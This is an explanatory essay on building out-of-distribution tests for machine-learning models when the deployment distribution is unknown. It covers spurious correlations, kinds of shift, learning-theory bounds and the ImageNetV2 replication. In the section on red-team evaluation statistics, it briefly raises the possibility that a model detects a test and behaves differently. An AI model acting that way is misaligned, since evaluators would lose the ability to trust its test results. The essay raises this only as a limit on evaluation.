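# Designing out-of-distribution tests when the true data distribution is unknown

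## What out-of-distribution testing is for

Out-of-distribution testing measures how well a machine-learning model performs on data that differ from its training data. Developers and outside evaluators run these tests because a model that does well on familiar data may do badly in a hospital or country that its training data didn't cover. The tests supplement the older, simpler procedure of testing a model on examples held out from its original dataset, which nearly every machine-learning project still uses.

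### The ordinary test

To build a model that names the animal in a photograph, a developer collects photographs labelled with the right answer and divides them at random into three sets. The learning algorithm adjusts the model until it gets most of the training set right. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on that set. The developer uses the validation set to make decisions that the algorithm leaves open, such as how large the model should be or when to stop training. Because the developer keeps whichever version scores best on the validation set, that score tends to overstate the model's accuracy. The developer therefore leaves the test set unused until the end and publishes the model's score on it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* presents this split as the one simple trick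 that machine learning depends on, with anything allowed on the training set and models compared on the test set.

The split is good at catching memorisation, since a model that has only stored its training examples will fail on new ones. It also gives a precise estimate of the error rate. Suppose a model gets 5 per cent of 10,000 test photographs wrong. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the developer can be fairly sure that the error rate on further photographs from the same source is between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent. A million more test photographs would narrow that range but would still measure performance only on that source.

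The reason is that the data are divided at random. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this makes the test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training set. The same process generated and sampled both, so anything peculiar to the training data is equally present in the test data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adds that researchers shuffle data, which nature does not do. Its example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets contained similar blends of writers. This made the two sets more alike but discarded the evidence of how handwriting varies between groups of writers.

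### A cow on a beach

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. A classifier that ignores the animals and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 1,900 of the 2,000 right, or 95 per cent. It will also get about 95 per cent on a test set that the developer sets aside at random, because the same proportions hold there. Another classifier, which looks at the shape of the animal and sometimes errs on blurred pictures, might score 95 per cent too, so the i.i.d. test does not distinguish them. The developer can distinguish them by testing both on photographs of cows on a beach, because the first classifier will label every one a camel.

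The cow-and-camel case is a thought experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues made well known. It goes back to three real photographs of cows in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Beery and colleagues showed the labels that a commercial service, ClarifAI, gave to the photographs, and did not train a cow classifier themselves. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach picture, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

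The same paper also provides stronger evidence than those three pictures. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from ten of twenty automatic cameras in the American Southwest. It named the wrong species in 19.06 per cent of pictures that those ten cameras took on other days, and in 41.04 per cent of pictures from nine locations absent from training, although the species were the same and their overall mix was similar. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the training locations. Cropping removes most of the scenery, so the scenery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differ from place to place.

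The ambiguity in the cow example also arises with newer models. Researchers built the CounterAnimals benchmark to measure how much CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, depends on backgrounds. They sorted pictures into easy and hard sets by CLIP's accuracy. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined the failures and found that most came from confusing similar classes of animal, not from the background. However, the wider problem persists in larger models. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current vision-language models on some 40,000 yes-or-no questions about objects that were out of place in a scene or had an unusual form. The models did notably worse than on ordinary pictures, even though the objects belonged to common categories.

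### The vocabulary of shift

A distribution describes which cases occur and how often. For a task with inputs X and correct answers Y, it gives the probability P(X, Y) of every pairing. People only observe a sample, a finite number of cases drawn from the distribution, such as the 2,000 photographs above.

The probability of a pairing splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often different inputs occur, for instance how often a photograph shows a pasture. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", describes how likely each answer is to be right for a given input, for instance how likely it is that the animal in a particular photograph is a cow. A distribution shift is any difference in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*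 (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) counts six other names for the same idea in the literature. The paper's use of "test" data can also confuse readers, because it means whatever data the model receives after release, not the held-out third part of a train/validation/test split.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives an example of each from lending. Covariate shift occurs when wages rise as an economy grows, and the incomes on loan applications rise with them. Concept shift occurs when the lender's policy changes overnight, and an applicant with the same details may get a different decision. The wage example may also involve concept shift, because P(Y|X) changes if an income that used to be comfortable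 now leaves a borrower stretched.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule to be learned does not. A model's score can still fall even if it learned the right rule, because the new cases may be harder. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the input is a single number x, and the probability that the answer is "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)). The answer is almost certainly "no" for clearly negative x and "yes" for clearly positive x, and is uncertain only near zero. The inputs cluster around −2 and 2 in training, and around −1 and 1 after the shift, which is nearer the uncertain zone. The best possible classifier answers "yes" whenever x is positive, before and after the shift. Averaging its errors over each distribution gives an error rate of about 0.5 per cent in training and about 6 per cent after the shift.

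The definitions also have a gap, which *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out. If the training distribution contains no inputs of some kind, P(Y|X) is undefined for them in training, so the new P(Y|X) has nothing to differ from. For example, if no training photograph shows a beach, the data alone cannot determine whether the beach pictures are a covariate shift. People call them one because they already know that the background doesn't change whether an animal is a cow.

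A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of the task and may not hold elsewhere. In the imagined collection, the probability that a picture shows a cow, given that it shows sand, is 5 per cent. In a set of beach photographs of cows, it is 100 per cent. The right answer for each whole picture has not changed, but the relation between the answer and the sand has reversed. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that data from several sources can reveal such patterns. If 80 per cent of cow pictures from one country have a green background and 90 per cent of those from another do, the link between cows and green is strong but varies between countries, which is a reason to distrust it. Pooling the two collections hides this difference.

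The stakes are higher in medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a model for spotting collapsed lungs that learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model will do well on patients already in treatment but may miss the undiagnosed patients it is meant to help.

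### Three things called "the true distribution"

Arguments about out-of-distribution tests often appeal to "the true distribution", and the phrase can refer to three different things.

The training distribution is the process that produced the model's training data. It includes everything that determined which examples ended up in the data, such as who took the pictures and which pictures a filter removed. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) always means outside this distribution, so the term only has meaning relative to a particular model or training set. A developer who collected the data has a sample from this distribution and can often gather more, but an outsider testing the model may have no sample at all. Lin and colleagues faced this problem with vision-language models, most of which are either closed or open only in their parameters, the numbers set by training.

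Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators and found a mean score of 41. Training data was among the subjects on which companies tended to do poorly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases of downloadable models and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. California and the European Union now require summaries of what training datasets contain, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such disclosures leave out the practices and rationales behind the data. A more basic limitation for test designers is that a summary gives them no sample of the data to compare with their test inputs. Researchers who need to be certain what a model has seen sometimes train a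 small one themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a corpus of machine-written children's stories with practically no spelling mistakes, so that the researchers could add typos and know these were new to the model.

People may instead mean the deployment distribution, the process that produces a model's inputs in real use. Before release, this process does not fully exist, and a designer can at best sample from a pilot or a similar product. After release, whoever runs the service can sample from its logs, though the distribution may keep changing as users and their purposes change. Outsiders are again at a disadvantage. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a report on the same index, lists how people use the models as one of the topics on which the whole industry is opaque. An independent evaluator may therefore have no sample from either distribution.

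The third candidate is the task distribution, the full range of cases that the designer wants the model to handle. The designer has to decide what it includes, so collecting more data will not reveal it. Two reasonable designers may disagree about whether "recognise cows" includes calves, cows in fog or a cow in a cartoon. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that the intended solution, the rule that people want the model to learn, depends on who is judging, although people often have clear expectations. They also use the intended solution to rule out pointless tests. White noise is out-of-distribution for a model trained on photographs, but it has no right answer, so it cannot show whether the model generalises. A useful test case is therefore outside the training distribution but within the task distribution.

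An out-of-distribution test may be a fair part of the task and still differ greatly from the conditions of deployment. For example, a model that recognises cows can fairly be tested on beach photographs, but those photographs are of little use to a farmer who wants to install the model in a milking barn.

### Answering well and noticing the unfamiliar

OOD generalisation concerns whether a model still gives the right answer when the data have shifted, while OOD detection, a separate line of work, concerns whether a system detects that an input is unfamiliar, so that it can decline to answer or call for help. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie, which it should reject because none of its categories fits. Researchers call this a semantic shift, meaning that the new inputs belong to classes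 absent from training. A cow on a beach is different, because "cow" is one of the model's classes and the model should give that answer.

Whether a system should classify an unfamiliar input or reject it depends on what people want from the system. For most image classifiers, they want correct answers under covariate shift and rejection under semantic shift. Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk uses such as medical imaging, people may prefer a system that rejects any input unlike its training data, even one it could have classified correctly.

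Success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors check whether a model is unsure of its answer, or whether its internal representation of an input is far from those of the training examples. Neither is the same as checking where the input came from. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with full confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. In one demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A standard detection method then scored 0.537 at picking out dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

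The designer of a generalisation test has to decide how the test data will differ from the training data, usually without knowing how the deployment data will differ. A random split is enough for an i.i.d. test. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the designer of a shifted test must choose how to divide or alter the data, work out what kind of shift has resulted, and ask whether any model could cope with it. The training sample does not determine which changes will occur in deployment, and far more are possible than any test can include, so the designer has to pick a few. How well the score reflects performance in deployment depends on how closely those few resemble the changes the model will meet there.

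## Why data cannot reveal the true distribution

A designer might hope to work out from existing data which changes a model will meet in deployment, and then build the test around those changes. The case against this hope has four steps:

1. A score on shifted data is informative about real use only if the shift in the test resembles the shift that the model will meet.
2. Whether it does depends on the deployment distribution.
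3. The designer does not know the deployment distribution.
4. What the score means for real use therefore depends on the designer's beliefs about deployment.

Recent work on evaluation supports linking a score to the conditions of deployment. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies safety tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Kaur lists three requirements for any inference from such a test to deployment: enough test cases, inputs that represent those in deployment, and a result that holds beyond the cases tested. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of deployment as part of the claim. Its example is automated driving, where developers evaluate a system for particular places, roads, traffic and weather, and need further evidence before extending the conclusion to others.

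Designers differ in how much they know about deployment. A bank can expect next month's loan applicants to look much like this month's, while the developer of a general-purpose chatbot may have little idea who will use it or for what. Neither has a sample of future data, so both have to extrapolate from the data they have. Collecting more training data improves their estimate of the training distribution, which a finite sample does not fully determine, but even knowing that distribution exactly would not tell them the deployment distribution.

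### What a sample leaves open

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that no test can establish whether a new input came from the same distribution as a given training set. For any training set and any input outside it, one can construct a distribution that could have produced the training set and that gives the new input any chosen probability.

A good deal depends on the words "could have produced". Suppose a designer has 1,000 photographs and none of them shows a cow on a frozen lake. One possible distribution gives such pictures a probability of zero. Another gives them a probability of 0.001 and multiplies the probability of everything else by 0.999 to make room. Each of the 1,000 photographs is then 0.999 times as likely as before, so the whole sample is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, times as likely. That ratio is much too close to 1 for the data to decide between the two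 distributions. The same calculation for other probabilities gives very different results:

| Probability of a cow on a frozen lake | Likelihood of the sample, relative to a probability of zero |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| 0.5 | about 10^−301 |

Hubinger's claim is literally true because none of these numbers is zero, but for practical purposes the sample rules out a distribution in which half of all pictures show cows on frozen lakes. If something never occurs in n independent cases, its probability is probably below about 3/n. A sample of 1,000 therefore limits how common an unseen kind of picture can be, but cannot show that it never occurs.

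Rare kinds of pictures can also make up a large share of the data together. If half of all pictures belonged to 1,000 different kinds, each with a probability of 0.0005, a sample of 1,000 pictures would miss about 600 of those kinds. The missed kinds would make up about 30 per cent of future pictures from the same source.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Hubinger that it is important that data do not come labelled with their true distribution, and that nobody can add this label later, but that this matters little for i.i.d. data. Shah also recognised Hubinger's claim as a form of the no-free-lunch theorem, and Hubinger agreed. Under this theorem, no learning method does better than guessing on unseen inputs if every possible set of right answers is equally likely. For example, if three unseen photographs each show a cow or a camel, there are eight possible sets of right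 answers. Any classifier's answers will match one set completely and another not at all, and their average accuracy across all eight will be 50 per cent.

Shah doubted that the theorem matters much in practice. If the world were as patternless as the theorem assumes, a model would do no better than chance on its validation set and the developer would not release it. Hubinger answered that the theorem still shows where good performance comes from. Many rules fit the training data equally well, and a model does well on new inputs when the rules its learning method favours happen to suit the world.

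Shah's reply is convincing for i.i.d. data, because the developer can always set aside more examples from the same source and look. Under a distribution shift it offers less reassurance, because before release the developer has no validation set from deployment. (Hubinger and Shah went on to discuss random checks of a model's answers during real use, which would supply one.)

### A bound with an unknown term

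Learning theory offers a more exact account of what someone would need to know. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier that learns from one distribution, the source, and then has to work on another, the target. For tasks with two possible answers, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The published version has a further term for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from a sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

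The divergence and λ (lambda) both depend on the set of classifiers that the developer is willing to consider. Any two classifiers in the set disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the set achieves, so a small λ means that one classifier works well on both source and target inputs.

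To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the smallest total error on the source and target. On the target, the developer's classifier can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these limits gives the bound.

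In the cow-and-camel example, suppose the set contains only two classifiers, one that uses the background and one that uses the animal's shape. Each is wrong on 5 per cent of training pictures, and their errors are independent, so they disagree on 9.5 per cent of those pictures. The target pictures all show cows on beaches. The background classifier gets all of them wrong and the shape classifier still gets 5 per cent wrong, so they disagree on 95 per cent. Half the divergence is the difference between 95 and 9.5, which is 85.5 percentage points. The shape classifier has the smaller combined error, so λ is 5 + 5, or 10 points. Because both classifiers have the same source error, they have the same bound on target error, 5 + 85.5 + 10, or 100.5 per cent. This is almost exactly right for the background classifier, whose target error is 100 per cent, but useless for the shape classifier, whose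 target error is 5 per cent.

A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs. With unlabelled beach photographs, the developer could find that the two classifiers disagree on 95 per cent of them, but not which classifier is right, and λ depends on that. Ben-David and colleagues explain that one cannot in general assume any relation between the correct labels in the source and those in the target, so estimating λ requires labelled target data. Anyone with enough of those data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from the source, and an evaluator could use the same data to measure the model's target error directly, without the bound.

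In their own experiments, they classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. They treated λ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product, so a single classifier probably works well for all of them. This was reasonable, but they based it on knowledge of how people write reviews rather than on the data.

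The bound holds for any two distributions, so a test designer can treat the shifted test distribution as the source and the deployment distribution as the target. The model's error in deployment is then at most its error on the test distribution, plus half the divergence between test and deployment, plus the λ for that pair. The requirement that a test resemble deployment then means, precisely, that the divergence and λ should both be small. Before release, the designer usually has no deployment inputs, labelled or unlabelled, and so cannot estimate either quantity.

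*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that a model can generalise to a new distribution only if that distribution is related to those it learned from, and that theory must make the assumed relation explicit. It describes the most common mistake as naming a type of shift without checking whether what is assumed to stay stable plausibly does. In covariate shift, for example, the right answer for each input is assumed to stay the same.

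### When two possible worlds look identical

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learning method with labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples can get round the unknown term in general. Covariate shift and a small divergence do not guarantee success, nor do covariate shift and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, and adding covariate shift brings no further benefit.

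Their construction uses alternating points on a line, like house numbers on a street. A gas company has records for the odd-numbered houses on a long street, and none of them has a gas supply. It wants to predict which even-numbered houses have one. Because odd and even numbers alternate, any simple rule, such as "houses below number 60 have gas", picks out nearly the same share of each group. Each house has only one right answer, so the covariate shift assumption holds.

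The company's records and its list of even house numbers would be the same whether every even-numbered house had gas or none did. If its method predicts gas for 30 per cent of these houses, it is wrong for 70 per cent of them in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. The two error rates add up to 100 per cent whatever the method predicts, so in at least one case it is wrong for half the houses or more.

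Like the company, an evaluator who tests the method only on odd-numbered houses cannot tell which of the two worlds they are in. The method could score perfectly in either, however many odd-numbered houses the evaluator tests. Visiting a few even-numbered houses would help, but in the theorem's terms that means obtaining labelled target data.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every situation consistent with the stated assumptions, including contrived ones, so it does not show that learning usually fails when the distribution changes. Someone who knows that gas mains often run along one side of a street would suspect that odd and even houses differ, and would not trust records from only one side. The theorem shows that such knowledge has to come from outside the data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about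 how source and target are related, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and that number is enormous for photographs or sentences. They also identified settings in which most of the required data can be unlabelled target examples, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

### Copying a known procedure

Researchers may fail to reproduce the distribution of even an existing dataset, despite having a good written account of how it was made. The best-known case is ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the test set of ImageNet, which was for years the standard collection of labelled photographs in computer vision. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2 to find out whether a decade of competition on the same test images had inflated the scores.

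They followed the original procedure closely. They took candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, limited to uploads from a similar period, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to choose the images that matched each label. The share of workers who chose an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy it is to recognise. They then picked 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

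If the copy had been exact and the original scores accurate, each model's accuracy should have stayed within about one percentage point of its earlier value. Instead, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model on the original test set fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. A similar copy of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, lowered accuracy by 3 to 15 points.

The results did not fit the pattern expected from overuse of the old test set. Later models, which had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, should have lost the most accuracy, but the ranking of the models hardly changed and the more accurate ones lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they assembled two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8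 points lower on the matched images, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70 per cent of workers had chosen, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers chose most often. All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures from the same website. Recht and colleagues called the original distributions "astonishingly hard to replicate" and noted that people typically lack a precise definition of them.

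*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the drop to the matching step. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. The paper compares the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. In those flips the selected coins match the rigged ones perfectly, but further flips would show that they are fair. Similarly, most Flickr candidates were less recognisable than ImageNet pictures, so a candidate's high measured frequency was often due to which workers happened to judge it.

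Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, whereas the earlier measurements had put the new images slightly higher, at 73 per cent against 71. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. They also repeated the original matching with five workers per image instead of ten, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicted.

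ImageNetV2 was meant to have no shift from the original dataset, but its makers introduced one without noticing. Their measurements could not reveal it because they had used those same measurements to choose the images. Other researchers found most of the cause by collecting new measurements of both sets. Some copies do match, however. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) reports that a reconstruction of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, closely matched the original and showed no sign that reuse had inflated the scores. Accuracy did fall considerably when the questions concerned other kinds of text. A designer trying to anticipate deployment has no original to compare against, as there was for both of these copies.

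### Why the test still has value

An out-of-distribution score therefore rests on assumptions about deployment. The test can still be useful, because the designer's beliefs about deployment are often much better than guesses. For example, someone building a cow detector for dairy farms knows that its images will include mud and poor light, and that they are unlikely to include a beach.

Kaur objects to a similar leap from sound criticisms of safety benchmarks to the view that the benchmarks are nearly worthless, and compares the case to medicine. Early drug trials were often too small to detect rare harms, and regulators approved drugs that turned out to be dangerous, including thalidomide. The response was to require larger, better-planned trials and to limit each claim to what the trial could support.

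People can also write down the assumptions behind a test and check some of them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) does this for a randomised trial in which people consulted language models about medical conditions. The models identified the condition 95 per cent of the time when given a complete description written by doctors, but people using the models identified it 34 per cent of the time, no better than people without a model.

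Raman and colleagues then dropped the benchmark's assumptions one at a time. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with ones written by patients lowered accuracy to 83 per cent, and then allowing a conversation instead of a single question lowered it to 64 per cent. They attributed the remaining 30 points to what happens after the model answers, because the benchmark treated that answer as the final decision, whereas in the trial the person decided. The shares would have differed if they had dropped the assumptions in another order, and may not apply to other cases. Still, about half of the gap came from features that a better benchmark could have included, while no set of questions for the model alone could have captured the rest.

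One proposal is for designers to publish the assumptions behind each benchmark. The designer records who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one question or a conversation, and who makes the final decision. A hospital considering the model can then mark which of these assumptions hold in its own setting. This gives the hospital specific differences to investigate instead of a general worry that deployment may be different, although it does not reveal the deployment distribution.

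### Failing and passing

Not knowing the deployment distribution affects the interpretation of good and bad test results differently. Suppose a developer claims that a model recognises cows against any background. If the model labels cows on beaches as camels, the claim is false whatever the deployment distribution is. Passing the beach test supports the claim for beaches, but the model may still fail on snow, and a thousand more beach photographs would not show whether it does.

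Developers more often make claims about rates, such as that harmful answers are rare, and a single failure can be much weaker evidence against them. Kaur works out how strongly a test of 520 prompts can show whether a model gives harmful answers 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of the time. A tester should expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. A test with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher. A test with exactly one is about 7 times as likely at the lower rate, so a single failure here is evidence for the lower rate.

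When harms are rarer, a clean result is much weaker evidence for the lower rate. If the two candidate rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, while a single harmful answer is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher one. For a test of this size, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result when the higher candidate rate is below about 0.13 per cent. These figures apply to deployment only if the prompts represent it and the model does not detect the test and behave differently.

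A failure also needs checking before anyone treats it as a refutation. The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 at first looked like a large failure to generalise to equivalent images, but most of it came from images that were harder than the dataset's makers had believed. A wrong label or an input outside the task can also make a good model look bad. A genuine failure disproves the general claim but doesn't show how often the problem will arise in use.

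## Choosing which change in the data to test

The designer of an out-of-distribution test first has to decide what the test is meant to evaluate. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes evaluating a learning method from evaluating an application. The first means comparing ways of training a model, and the second means predicting what will happen when people use a particular model in a particular setting. The paper compares asking "Is this a good model?" to asking "Is this a good glass?", which depends on whether the glass is for a toddler or for serving wine to one's boss.

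An artificial change may be enough for comparing learning methods. Researchers who invent a way of training classifiers to ignore backgrounds can test it on pictures with the backgrounds swapped, even if nobody will ever submit such a picture. A hospital that wants to buy a model for reading scans, however, needs to know how well the model will work with the hospital's own patients and machines. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language, computer vision and medical imaging, and found that i.i.d. test data were the norm. This suited the researchers, who mostly wanted to understand learning methods. But people who build applications may adopt the same procedures even though they don't suit that purpose.

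### Four kinds of out-of-distribution data

The least demanding choice is to test any change in the data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines out-of-distribution data as any sample outside the in-distribution set. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it counts both houses and breeds missing from the training data as out-of-distribution. The classifier should label an unfamiliar breed of dog as a dog but reject a house, so one score for both would be hard to interpret. The text also separates "near" from "far" samples by their distance from the training set, which indicates how easy a sample is to detect but not whether the model should classify it.

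In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise definitions of this type, which they call difference-in-distribution. They worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on out-of-distribution data in general.

Farquhar and Gal distinguish four kinds of out-of-distribution data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Judging by their names, each corresponds to a different way of obtaining test data.

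A designer can create a transformed distribution by altering familiar examples. ImageNet-C, for instance, adds blur, noise or artificial snow to ImageNet pictures. The altered pictures keep their original labels, as Mukhoti (2023) explains in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*. Nobody has to label them again, but the method can only test changes that someone can program.

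A related distribution consists of data for the same task from a different source. Camelyon17-WILDS contains microscope images from several hospitals, showing tissue that may contain tumours, so a designer can train a model on some hospitals and test it on another. The wildlife cameras at new locations are a similar case. These changes occur in practice, but usually several occur at once. If accuracy falls at a new hospital, the cause could be the scanner, the preparation of the tissue or the patients.

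A complement distribution contains what the training distribution leaves out, such as object classes the model never learned. ImageNet-O, for example, contains pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 usual categories. Designers mostly use such data to test whether a model can detect unfamiliar inputs. There are many more absent classes than any test can include. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) object to treating any other dataset as out-of-distribution, and recommend choosing differences in meaning that matter in a specified context. For example, a machine that sorts household waste has to detect batteries, but it won't be used on images of handwritten digits.

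For a synthetic distribution, the designer writes the process that generates the data. In the usual procedure, as Yu and colleagues describe it, the designer draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and divides each input into a part whose relation to the answer is stable and a part whose relation varies. In Colored MNIST, a simple example, handwritten digits are coloured red or green so that the colour predicts the right answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. The designer of such a test knows exactly what has changed, but has no evidence that anything similar happens outside the dataset.

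The categories overlap, since Colored MNIST is also a transformation of ordinary MNIST. They are still useful because each requires a different kind of caution in interpreting the score.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, classify shifts by what changes in the data, not by how the designer obtained them. They consider features irrelevant to the task, such as the background in a picture of an animal. In a diversity shift, some values of these features appear only in the test data or only in the training data. In a correlation shift, the same values appear in both, but their relation to the right answer changes. If the training pictures showed only grass and sand, testing the model on cows on snow would be a diversity shift. It would be a correlation shift if most cows were on grass in the training pictures and on sand in the test pictures.

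Both kinds have a formula. Let z be a value of the irrelevant feature, y a possible answer, p a probability in training and q a probability in the test. For features with separate values, such as grass and sand, the formulas are:

diversity shift = ½ × Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions

correlation shift = ½ × Σ √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, where the first sum is over values of z that occur in both distributions and the second is over answers

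Each measure runs from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to a feature that is rare in either distribution.

In the imagined cow-and-camel collection, half the pictures show grass and half show sand. The animal is a cow in 95 per cent of the grass pictures and 5 per cent of the sand pictures. If the test set reverses these two percentages, the probability of a cow changes by 0.9 for each background, and so does the probability of a camel, for a total change of 1.8. The square root of the product of each background's training and test shares is 0.5. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.8), or 0.9, and the diversity shift is zero. If every test picture showed snow instead, the diversity shift would be ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1, and the correlation shift would be zero because no background would occur in both sets.

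Ye and colleagues assume that the same rule gives the right answers in training and in the test. Both kinds of shift are therefore covariate shifts, so reporting only "covariate shift" does not tell readers which kind the test contains.

Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities for real datasets by training a network to tell training examples from test examples and applying the formulas to the features it uses. They checked the method on versions of Colored MNIST. The estimated correlation shift was zero when colour had the same relation to the answer in both sets, and 0.67 when they reversed the relation. The earth mover's distance, a general measure of distance between distributions, was nearly the same in the two cases, at 0.06 and 0.08. They also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, whose makers had intended none.

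The method needs labelled examples from both distributions, so a designer can use it to describe a finished test but not to predict which kind of shift will occur in deployment.

### How the choice picks the winner

The choice of shift can decide which of two models looks better. Consider two models that identify objects. Model A uses shape and is right 85 per cent of the time, whatever the colour. Model B uses colour. It is right 90 per cent of the time when colour has its usual relation to the answer, and 10 per cent of the time when that relation is reversed. If a share w of the test pictures are reversed, model B scores

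90 × (1 − w) + 10 × w = 90 − 80w per cent

| Share of reversed pictures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 90 |
| 6.25% | 85 | 85 |
| 25% | 85 | 70 |
| 50% | 85 | 50 |
| 100% | 85 | 10 |

Model B wins only if fewer than 6.25 per cent of the pictures are reversed. The models are the same in every row, so the ranking depends on the designer's choice of w. If the designer chose w to match deployment, the ranking reflects their belief about deployment, but it may not reflect anyone's belief if they chose 50 per cent for convenience.

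The designer can avoid building this choice into the result by publishing separate scores for ordinary and reversed pictures. Users of the models can then apply their own value of w, and they only need to know whether it is above or below 6.25 per cent. If a random sample of 47 pictures from deployment contains no reversed ones, that is reasonable evidence that w is below 6.25 per cent, because such a sample would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if w were 6.25 per cent or more.

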